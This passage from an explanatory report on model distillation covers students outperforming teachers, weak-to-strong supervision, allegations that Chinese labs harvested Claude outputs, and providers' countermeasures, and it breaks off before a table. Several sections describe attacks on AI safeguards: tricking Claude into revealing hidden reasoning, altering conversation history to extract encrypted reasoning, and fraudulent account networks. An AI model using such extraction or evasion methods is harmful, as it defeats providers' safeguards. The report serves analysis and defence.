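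The result means less when the teacher is another model, because a developer can lower that model's temperature or take a majority vote over its answers, neither of which is possible with a human player. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, for example, beat its teacher, R1, on AIME 2024, but only with a majority vote over 64 attempts at each problem, while R1's score was for single answers. A student that learns the majority answer doesn't need repeated attempts, but it doesn't necessarily do better than its teacher could with a vote over the same number of attempts.

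### Learning from an equal

A student can also beat a teacher of the same size. In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues trained image classifiers, then trained new networks of the same design to match the first ones' probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object, all four students of one design beat their teachers. One lowered the error rate from 17.69% to 16.69%, and the others improved by 0.8 to 1.3 points. More generations of students brought little further improvement. On CIFAR-10, an easier set with ten kinds of object, the three largest of the eight networks got slightly worse.

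These students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, not from the true labels. However, such teachers usually classify all their training photographs correctly, so their probabilities show both the true labels and which mistakes are plausible. When Furlanello and colleagues shuffled the probabilities of the wrong answers, the error rate in the example above was 17.43%, so only about a quarter of the gain remained.

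They also tested two small language models, whose teachers were far from perfect on their training text. The method worked only when the student also trained on the real text. The larger student's perplexity, another way of expressing loss, fell from 71.87 to 68.56.

Retraining may not be the best use of the extra computing power. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) averaged the predictions of an original image classifier and its successive students, then compared the result with the averaged predictions of classifiers trained independently from scratch. The independent classifiers did better, probably because their mistakes had less in common.

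In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) found similar gains when pretraining larger language models. They trained students with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, combining the ordinary loss on real text with a loss for matching the teacher. One teacher had the same size and amount of training as the student and differed only in its random starting point. Learning from this teacher improved the student's perplexity by 1.0% on text like its training data and 3.5% on other text, and its accuracy on 15 tests by 1.5%, compared with ordinary training. The student's accuracy was less than one percentage point higher than the teacher's.

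Even a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, raised the student's accuracy by 1.3%, although it made the student slightly worse at predicting text. The student learned from a mixture that gave real text four times as much weight as the teacher, and training on the teacher alone was generally worse. Lu and Liu reported the best of six mixtures for each kind of test, so gains this small are probably somewhat inflated.

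If the effect holds for much larger models, a frontier lab could benefit from distillation too, by using its previous flagship to help train the next one.

### Strong students with weak teachers

Busbridge and colleagues found students with lower losses than their teachers, even when training left out the ordinary loss on real text. This happened only when the student was larger than the teacher and had limited training. With enough text, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. A larger student can represent everything the teacher computes, so with enough examples it eventually copies the teacher, including its mistakes. Busbridge and colleagues acknowledge that this explains why the advantage disappears but not where it comes from. Their scaling law can't reproduce these cases because it always predicts the student's loss by adding a penalty to the teacher's.

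A strong student usually has knowledge of its own, which a weak teacher can bring out. OpenAI researchers studied this because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models in place of the human supervisors:

1. They trained a small model on a task with correct labels, which made it the weak supervisor.
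2. The supervisor labelled new examples, with some mistakes.
3. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels.
4. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels.

They measured how much of the difference between the weak supervisor and the correctly trained large model the student made up:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{large model with correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

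If the teacher scores 60%, the correctly trained model 90% and the student 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the other two. It has surpassed its teacher, but the teacher's mistakes have also lowered its score by 15 points.

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every test, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. On chess puzzles, students sometimes recovered over 40% when the supervisor was not much weaker, but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer.

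The researchers then changed the training to reward the student for sticking to its own confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It worked mainly because the student copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes.

As in the scaling-law experiments, too much imitation did harm. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose at first and then fell, and Burns and colleagues expect unlimited training data to reduce the share recovered to zero. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree, and a student that always agrees with its teacher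 gains nothing.

A follower with a good base model could use this effect to surpass a weaker teacher, such as an older open-weight model. But most of the ability would come from the follower's own pretraining, and training on the teacher's outputs would only help the follower apply it. A follower could not use the effect to surpass a frontier model with better pretraining.

### Choosing answers and combining teachers

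A checker can help where voting fails. Suppose a teacher solves a mathematics problem in 40% of its attempts and usually makes the same mistake in the others. A vote would probably choose the mistake. A developer who knows the right answer can instead sample five attempts from the teacher and keep only the correct ones. At least one will be correct 92% of the time. The student then trains on better solutions than the teacher usually writes, because the answer key adds information to the teacher's method that the teacher's outputs alone did not contain.

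Filtering can't produce a solution that the teacher never finds, and it works only where something can check the answer. It also doesn't guarantee that the student will learn everything in the solutions. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues in which a student trained on specialists' correct answers could recover most of the specialists' gains if the specialists were still similar to it. The student came close to matching its teachers but didn't surpass them.

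Several teachers can together answer more questions correctly than any one of them. Zhang and colleagues proved this for an idealised case in which each teacher is always right in its own area and guesses elsewhere. Because the wrong guesses are spread across different answers, the correct answer is the most common one, and a student that picks the most common answer is right in every area.

When a lab merges specialist models by distillation, the merged model can usually handle a wider range of tasks than any of them. Sometimes it also slightly beats a specialist in the specialist's own field, as Ma and colleagues' merged model did in mathematics.

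*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* gives an example with models that process images. One specialist had learned skills useful to robots, such as locating objects and judging how they are arranged. It averaged 56.0 on tests of these skills, while the merged student model averaged 57.1. Other specialists did better than this one on two of the tests, so the student could draw on the strengths of each.

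A follower could similarly combine outputs from several companies' models. Olmo 3, for example, used reasoning traces from both Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models. The follower would have to know which teacher to trust on which problems, and its model would stay weak in any area where all the teachers are weak.

### Going further in the direction the teacher improved

A developer can sometimes push a student past its teacher by comparing the teacher with an earlier version of itself. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, call this reward extrapolation. Suppose reinforcement learning turned an original model into the teacher. Ordinary on-policy distillation moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Reward extrapolation aims past them, in the direction in which the teacher had moved. Ignoring a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the target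 is

$$\log p^{S} = \log p^{T} + (\lambda - 1)\left(\log p^{T} - \log p^{R}\right)$$

where $p^S$, $p^T$ and $p^R$ are the probabilities that the student, the teacher and the original model give to an answer. At $\lambda = 1$ the student copies the teacher, and above 1 it goes further.

For example, suppose the original model used a good method in half of its attempts, and reinforcement learning raised this to 80%. With $\lambda = 1.25$, the student's target is 85%. But if the same training also raised a bad habit from 1% to 4% of attempts, the student's target for that habit is 5.6%. Extrapolation therefore relies on most of the changes from training being improvements.

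Yang and colleagues tested the method on copies of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on mathematics and another on programming, then used each to teach the original model. The scores are average percentages over four mathematics tests and three programming tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
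| Teacher after reinforcement learning | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Reward extrapolation ($\lambda$ = 1.25) | 48.0 | 62.1 |

To check whether the teacher had been easy to beat because its training stopped too soon, the researchers gave the mathematics teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning. It reached 46.9, still below the student, which had needed only 50 steps of distillation. But the student's lead is small, and the researchers chose $\lambda$ using the same tests they reported results on. At $\lambda = 1.5$, training could become unstable and scores fell.

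The method did not help students surpass a much larger teacher. When the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 59.7 in mathematics, the 4B student scored 45.3, compared with 42.6 for ordinary on-policy distillation. The same 4B model had scored 46.0 after reinforcement learning alone. The experiment wasn't designed to compare distillation with reinforcement learning, but the result suggests that a small model can sometimes improve as much from its own practice as from a strong teacher.

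A later method called SD-OPD trained a student that outscored the same teacher. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), the 8B student averaged 76.1% on six tests and the teacher averaged 73.8%, while students trained with ordinary on-policy distillation or reward extrapolation stayed below the teacher. The student has fewer total parameters than the teacher, but it uses more per token because the teacher is a mixture-of-experts model.

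Reward extrapolation is of little use to a lab that collects a closed model's outputs, because the method needs the teacher's token probabilities. It works best with token probabilities from the teacher's earlier version as well, and the teacher's owner has both.

### Feedback from outside the teacher

Imitation can pass on only the information in the teacher's outputs. For example, if a teacher would write the same outputs whether an algorithm was fast or slow, no amount of training on them could show a student which it was. Running the algorithm would reveal its speed. A student can interpret the information in the outputs better than the teacher did, or combine it with knowledge from its own pretraining, but it needs another source to learn anything else.

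Reinforcement learning provides such a source, because the reward depends on the outcome of the student's own attempts. *Dr. OPD* (2026) combines this reward with feedback from the teacher. The teacher scores the student's tokens, and the student's success or failure on each problem determines which scores it follows more closely. With this method, a 1.7B Qwen3 student surpassed its 4B teacher's average score in mathematics, while with ordinary on-policy distillation it scored well below the teacher.

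More often, developers use the two methods one after the other. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model, for example, learned mostly from the worked answers of the much smaller QwQ-32B, then gained 15 points on AIME 2024 from reinforcement learning. The teacher's answers set the student's starting level for reinforcement learning without limiting how far it could improve.

### Evidence from the largest models

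Few of these experiments involved models near the frontier. GPT-4 was a frontier model when Burns and colleagues used it as a student, but most of their tasks only required choosing between two answers. Xiaomi's merged flagship, MiMo-V2-Flash, surpassed its specialists only slightly and only on some tests.

OpenAI, Alibaba and Xiaomi used their own models as teachers, so their experiments don't test whether a follower's flagship could learn from a closed frontier model's text and then beat that model at most of what it does.

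Followers surpass older frontier models. If Chinese models trail by an average of seven months, a typical new one is about as capable as the best American model of seven months ago, and more capable than earlier teachers. This is the best evidence that a follower can build a model that is broadly better than one it once learned from. It doesn't show what caused the improvement, because by then the lab may also have had newer teachers, more chips and more reinforcement learning of its own.

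Surpassing the current frontier is harder because there is no newer teacher to learn from. A follower can filter and combine the outputs it already has at relatively little cost. To gain capabilities that no available teacher has, it would have to run its own experiments and reinforcement learning, paying for the kind of search that distillation had let it avoid.

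## How much follower labs have taken from frontier models

Anthropic's published counts add up to more than 200 million exchanges between Chinese AI companies and its Claude models by the end of July 2026. An exchange is one request and Claude's answer. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute, and outsiders can't check its counts. Even so, there is better evidence for how much follower labs took than for how much it improved their models.

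### Anthropic's counts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of harvesting Claude's outputs. In a letter dated June 10, it accused Alibaba of doing the same, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven companies and gave minimum exchange counts for five of them.

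| Company | Source | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | 150,000 | About 24,000 for all three companies |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | 3.4 million | Hundreds, included in the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | 13 million | Included in the 24,000 |
| Alibaba | June | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
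| Alibaba | September | May to July | 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | 23 million | 5,380 for one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Not given |
| Z.ai | September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 273 for one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

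The two Alibaba periods overlap from May 1 to June 5, which is 36 of the 45 days in the June letter, so adding the two counts would probably count much of the letter's traffic twice. If the letter's traffic was steady, about 23 million of its 28.8 million exchanges fell within the later period. Subtracting them from the combined 180 million leaves about 157 million exchanges from April 22 to July 31.

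On that assumption, Alibaba's traffic rose from 640,000 exchanges a day to 2.3 million after June 5. That is possible, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day. But Anthropic may also have learned later that more of the May traffic came from Alibaba. Anthropic doesn't explain how the two counts relate.

DeepSeek's figure changed the most. The February report counted 150,000 exchanges, which Nathan Lambert reasonably called a very small number. The July count is 80 times as large and covers only two weeks. Some of those exchanges were requests from DeepSeek's own customers. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded such requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' work and saved at least some of them for training.

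Not every exchange became training text. Anthropic says that Z.ai used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and that Alibaba also had Claude help build its training software. The counts are too low in other ways, because Anthropic gives none for SenseTime, which it says bought records of Claude conversations from resellers, or for MiniMax, which it says set up a shell company to resell access to American models and collect the exchanges.

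The counts also exclude other providers' models. Google Cloud describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs.

Anthropic says it identified the companies in the February report from internet addresses, details attached to the requests, and information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic has published only summaries of it, not the records. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American technology-policy organisation SCSP, warns that the February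 and June figures are a provider's allegations and that nobody has independently verified them. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' request for comment on the June letter.

### What the exchanges contain

Anthropic counted 13 million exchanges by MiniMax but doesn't report the amount of text, which training depends on. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens, rounding the count down to 10 million exchanges and using Lambert's suggestion of about 10,000 tokens per exchange. The full 13 million would give about 130 billion tokens.

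The largest uncertainty is what those 10,000 tokens include. A coding agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Suppose a task starts with a 5,000-token prompt and takes 50 requests, and Claude writes 500 tokens each time. Ignoring program output, the average exchange contains 17,750 tokens. Most of that is repeated text, and the whole task has only 30,000 tokens of distinct text, or 600 per exchange. The next table therefore also shows a low estimate of 1,000 tokens per exchange.

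| | Exchanges (million) | Billion tokens at 1,000 each | Billion tokens at 10,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, February count | 13 | 13 | 130 |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 | 12 | 121 |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 | 23 | 230 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 | 151 | 1,510 |

Even on the low estimate, each of these companies collected at least three times the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distill R1. Epoch AI's figure of 100 billion tokens would match the number used in all of Olmo 3's mid-training.

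The amounts are mostly small compared with pretraining data. Epoch AI's estimate for MiniMax is less than 2% of the 5.5 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3. Alibaba's total would be between 3% and 27% of the Olmo 3 total, or at most 5% of the 30 trillion tokens Microsoft used for its reasoning model. So the labs could have collected more than enough text for fine-tuning, but not enough to replace ordinary pretraining data. We can't tell from the volume alone how much of the text was good, new to the student model or ever used in training.

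### The American agencies' advisory

The US government makes a stronger claim about the effect of distillation. In April 2026, a White House memo said only that distillation let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese companies' AI development, rather than a supplement to it, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The document names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and says the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

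The agencies infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication. But text is cheap to collect, so a company can gather an enormous amount even if it contributes little. The agencies also say the six companies took "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from several American providers. Taken literally, that suggests closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange than 10,000, though the agencies probably didn't mean it as an estimate.

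Their account of DeepSeek lists 12 American models that the company allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek had released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek can't have used these later models to train the original versions, which were the ones that drew the world's attention to the company.

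The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and released V3.2 that December. This would explain most of the list, but not GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the alleged collection ended in mid-2025. At least one of the advisory's dates must be wrong or loosely worded.

Some other details also look unchecked. Moonshot's alleged teachers include both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for the same Google model. They also include OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, which is open-weight, so Moonshot didn't need to evade any controls to use it. These problems make the advisory poor evidence about which models were used to train which, but they don't show that the agencies are wrong about the harvesting, which agrees with Anthropic's reports.

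The agencies add that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. Buying that data would have added little, since 4 billion tokens at $25 per million would cost $100,000. The objection holds only if the "true cost" includes what American companies spent on developing the teacher models.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

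The most disputed claim is about Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026. Six days later, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. The September advisory repeats the claim that Moonshot took data from Claude Fable 5 and calls the data "significant". Neither statement included evidence that outsiders could examine. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence at the time and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

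NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* noted that Moonshot had not responded to the accusation. The company later reportedly replied that the 37 days between the releases of Fable 5 and K3 were too few to train a state-of-the-art model, but the only account of this reply found here is second-hand, in ignacyr's personal blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*. Lambert also thinks the dates leave little room for Fable 5 to have played a part. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claims that Moonshot was already testing K3 in April or May, but nobody has confirmed that.

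The timing makes it very unlikely that Fable 5 contributed much to K3's pretraining, but doesn't rule out fine-tuning on its outputs near the end. Training on 4 billion tokens takes about 1/7,500 of the computation needed to train the same model on 30 trillion. Collecting the text could also be quick, if DeepSeek really made 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks. But a long period of reinforcement learning usually follows such fine-tuning, and most of it would have had to fit into the few weeks that remained.

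Anthropic's September report gives little support to the claim about Fable. Anthropic says only one of the distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is by Z.ai, which gave up. In the one Moonshot operation Anthropic breaks down, the "vast majority" of forwarded requests went to Claude Opus. Some of the rest could have gone to Fable, and the government may have information from other companies. But the public evidence that K3 learned from older Claude models is much stronger than the evidence that it learned from Fable 5.

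In *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* (2026), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that distillation clearly explains part of K3's abilities, but nowhere near all of them. He notes that a preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index puts K3 exactly on the Chinese trend line. An exceptional gain from Fable should have put K3 above that line, but earlier models on the line may also have learned from American models, so K3's abilities don't settle how much it took from frontier models.

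K3 is reportedly surprisingly weak at cybersecurity, and Mowshowitz also passes on the hypothesis that this is because it learned largely from Fable, which refuses many cybersecurity tasks. But Moonshot may instead have trained K3 less on such tasks. Kratsios separately accused the company of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and using others in Thailand. If that is true, the extra computing power may also explain some of K3's progress.

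China's government presents the country's AI progress as its own work. Asked about the K3 accusation on July 23, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian attributed that progress to "greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology" and objected to politicising trade and technology (Gokce 2026, *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*). Chinese officials were less categorical in talks with the US Commerce Department that month. According to Reuters, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

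### Models that call themselves Claude

Shortly after K3's release, people shared a screenshot in which it introduced itself as Claude, made by Anthropic. The Russian-language outlet The Insider reports, in *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, that Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research then analysed many of K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. The AI Daily Brief describes K3 briefly calling itself Claude when someone asked about the weather in New York. Mowshowitz says this happens sometimes, but not usually.

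Anthropic's allegations suggest another explanation. If Moonshot was secretly forwarding some requests to Claude, a customer who asked Kimi for its name may have been talking to Claude. Greenblatt's analysis came out before Moonshot's planned release of K3's parameters on July 27. Testing a downloaded copy would avoid this problem because it can't forward requests.

A model can also pick up another model's name from the web, where people post many conversations with Claude and ChatGPT. Even when the name comes from deliberate distillation, it doesn't show how much the model benefited. Florian Brand, who discussed the question with Lambert on Interconnects, says a model learns how to behave in conversation, including what to call itself, during supervised fine-tuning, while its strongest abilities come from reinforcement learning.

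In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure distillation more systematically by looking for contradictions in models' statements about their own identity and measuring how closely different models' answers resembled one another. Most well-known models, including closed ones, showed a high degree of distillation. The exceptions were Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. Doubao's result is consistent with ByteDance's reported ban on distilling other companies' models.

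However, base models scored higher than models that had been trained further. The opposite would be more likely if the method mainly detected fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. One explanation is that base models pick up other models' writing from pretraining data, including web pages, and later training teaches them their own name and style. That later training could also hide real distillation. The scores therefore don't show whether a model was trained on a teacher's harvested answers or had only ordinary exposure to model-written text, and they don't measure ability.

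Comparing vocabulary has similar limits. This method finds words and phrases that a model uses unusually often, then groups models with similar vocabulary into something like a family tree. Epoch AI says such a tree could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but isn't sure how strong this evidence is. Epoch AI has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have been trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

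### What Chinese documents record

In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. These sources don't depend on an American provider identifying its customers. Reuters concluded that training on American models' outputs had spread from research into mainstream industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the data.

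Researchers have often openly described training models on frontier models' output. In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The team warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and refine non-Chinese training material for smaller Qwen models.

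A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was appealing because a team could pay for a difficult answer once and then keep training on it. Government guidance from January 2026 encourages distillation in manufacturing but doesn't tell companies to use American models.

This is the best independent evidence that the practice is widespread. But the named examples are modest projects, and most used teacher models that were no longer at the frontier by 2026. They are little evidence of how Alibaba or Moonshot trained their flagship models.

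### How much the outputs helped

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed that, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave a measurement. Anthropic says its research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the accused labs collected, but it doesn't publish the size of the gain, the student models or the tests.

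Anthropic's September report makes a large effect from distillation more plausible. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek tricked Claude into reproducing its hidden reasoning. If so, at least some of these labs' data was closer to the full reasoning traces that DeepSeek used to train smaller models on R1's output. Lambert considers such traces, with the accompanying tool calls, ideal for fine-tuning, though he thinks they gain a lab only a few months in a specific domain.

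The gap between American and Chinese models doesn't closely track the known harvesting. SCSP's approximate readings from an Epoch AI chart put the gap at 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024". Most of the narrowing had happened by then, and the gap grew during 2025 while the alleged campaigns continued. In 2026 it was down to 5 points, based on SCSP's scores of 163 for Fable 5 and 158 for K3. Harvesting had grown by then, but the Chinese labs also had more experience and larger models.

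Lambert argues that if distillation explained the strength of the best Chinese models, other developers could catch up by training on the outputs of GLM or K3, which they can run themselves. He says fine-tuning on those outputs hasn't let anyone catch up. This is good evidence that distillation isn't the full explanation, although few developers have a base model as large as K3's to train.

Brand says the most helpful comparison would be for a lab to fine-tune two copies of the same pretrained model, one on 10 million tokens from the latest Claude and the other on 10 million tokens from an open-weight model two generations older. He doesn't expect anyone to publish the result, because the lab would also have to reveal how it got Claude's reasoning.

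## How providers try to stop training on their outputs

Providers have given up revenue to stop competitors from training on their outputs, although nobody has published a measurement of how much this training improves a competitor's flagship model. Providers have to tell these competitors apart from customers who send similar requests, and most of their defences make the service worse for some honest customers.

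### Contracts and regional bans

*Distilling the arguments down*, an essay on AI and copyright, notes that AI companies have mostly relied on their terms of service, not intellectual-property law, to oppose distillation. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI" or to get around its rate limits and protective measures. A contract doesn't prevent distillation by itself, because the provider has to find out who broke it and then enforce it, which is hard against a foreign company using accounts in false names. Academics and small developers who train on a closed model's outputs also face some legal risk under these terms.

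Anthropic also prohibits the use of Claude in China, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks", according to The Hacker News (2026). The ban removes a Chinese lab's simplest way to buy outputs, but it also shuts out every Chinese customer who only wants to use the model. Labs can still buy access from resellers. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of these resellers, called "transfer stations". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that they charge a fraction of the official price.

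### Hiding the reasoning

Providers of closed models now usually show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace, so a student model cannot learn from the detailed steps. This also makes it harder for honest users to check how the model reached an answer.

Hiding the reasoning is harder when a model works through a long task, because the customer's program has to send the earlier reasoning back with each new request so that the model can continue from it. Anthropic encrypts this reasoning so that the customer can't read it, but its *Preserved thinking* says that distillers could get Claude to print it by altering the earlier conversation. The Economist's article in Hindustan Times says that such an exploit was discovered in August 2026 and that OpenAI has also moved to close it.

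Anthropic's system now checks that the earlier conversation is unchanged and returns an error if it isn't. The check covers all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several other recent models it covers only accounts created since August 31. On some models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it again, so a banned harvester can't continue with the same reasoning from a new account. This restriction also protects honest users who share transcripts, because the hidden reasoning may contain private information.

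Legitimate programs also alter the conversation history, for example to summarise the older parts of a long conversation or to add a tool. Their developers have to either switch to methods Anthropic supports or let the system drop the earlier reasoning, and dropping it can make the model write many more tokens. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

### Detecting and refusing harvesters

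A single harvesting request can look ordinary, so providers also look for patterns across accounts. The American agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, unusually heavy use of a subscription, and traffic on the scale of a large company. Banning the accounts cuts off the student model's supply of text until the harvester finds other accounts. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, according to SecurityBrief Asia. The network mixed harvesting requests with requests from unrelated customers, and new accounts could take over from banned ones.

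Anthropic shares technical signs of harvesting with other labs and cloud companies, and the agencies want much more of this sharing. SecureWorld points out that the companies are competitors and that the agencies did not say who would organise the exchange or what legal protection participants would have. It also warns that a large business customer, or someone running benchmarks, can look like a harvester. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which slows access for honest applicants.

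Another defence is a classifier, a program that reads requests and blocks those that seem designed to extract hidden reasoning. Anthropic says its classifier wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of honest requests. Even at that rate, many of the blocked requests can be honest if extraction attempts are rare. Suppose 1,000 of every million requests are extraction attempts and the classifier catches 900 of them. If it also blocks 0.1% of honest requests, that adds 999, so more than half of the blocked requests are honest. If extraction attempts are ten times as common, only about a tenth of the blocked requests are honest.

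Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests even when Claude writes no answer, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. If an answered request cost 10 cents and a blocked one cost 4 cents, someone collecting outputs to train a model, with 95% of their requests blocked, would pay for 19 blocked requests per answer. This would raise the cost of each answer from 10 cents to 86 cents. An honest customer with one request in 1,000 blocked would pay an extra 4 cents on a bill of about $100. But mistaken blocks are unlikely to be spread evenly among customers, and someone who studies how models reason could be blocked far more often than average.

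### Anthropic's results

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* announced on October 12, 2026 that early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90% to 99%. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic also says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts.

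These are Anthropic's own measurements, and they count only the harvesting it detects. If some harvesters have learned to avoid detection, the true reduction is smaller. Harvesting of ordinary answers may also have fallen less than harvesting of reasoning. Clubic reports that the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

Even a 99% cut might leave enough for fine-tuning. If a cut of 90% to 99% applied evenly to the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain, more than the roughly 800,000 examples used to train DeepSeek's small models. Those exchanges would be less useful without the reasoning, though, and a lab that wanted to cover many new skills would need more of them.

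The Economist reports that the measures might cost Anthropic about 5% to 7% of its revenue. It doesn't say how much of that loss would come from harvesters and how much from honest customers who leave. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company has already turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks.

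### Holding back the strongest models

A provider can protect its best model's outputs completely by keeping the model for its own staff, or partly by offering it only to selected customers. Competitors then can't learn from it directly, but customers have to wait and the provider loses sales.

Keeping a model hidden protects it less if the provider uses it to train a cheaper model that it releases, as Meta did with Llama 4 Behemoth. A competitor can then train its own model on the cheaper model's outputs and gain some of the hidden model's skills.

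### Answers that make worse training examples

Instead of refusing a suspicious request, a provider can answer it in a way that helps the customer but harms a student trained on the answer. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a way to do this as the teacher writes. It favours tokens that the teacher considers likely but that would make a student worse at a chosen task. The provider doesn't know which student model a competitor will train, so it estimates the harm with a small stand-in model. Each possible next token $x$ gets the score

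$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\log p^T(x)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(x)$$

where $p^T(x)$ is the teacher's probability for the token, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $\Delta(x)$ is the estimated harm from training on it. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets how much the harm counts.

Calculating the harm for every token would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues therefore copy the stand-in model and change the copy slightly in the direction that worsens its performance. A token gets a positive $\Delta$ if the worsened copy gives it a higher probability than the original does. The provider has to run both models for every token the teacher generates.

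The next table uses invented numbers to show the trade-off, with $\tau$ = 1.

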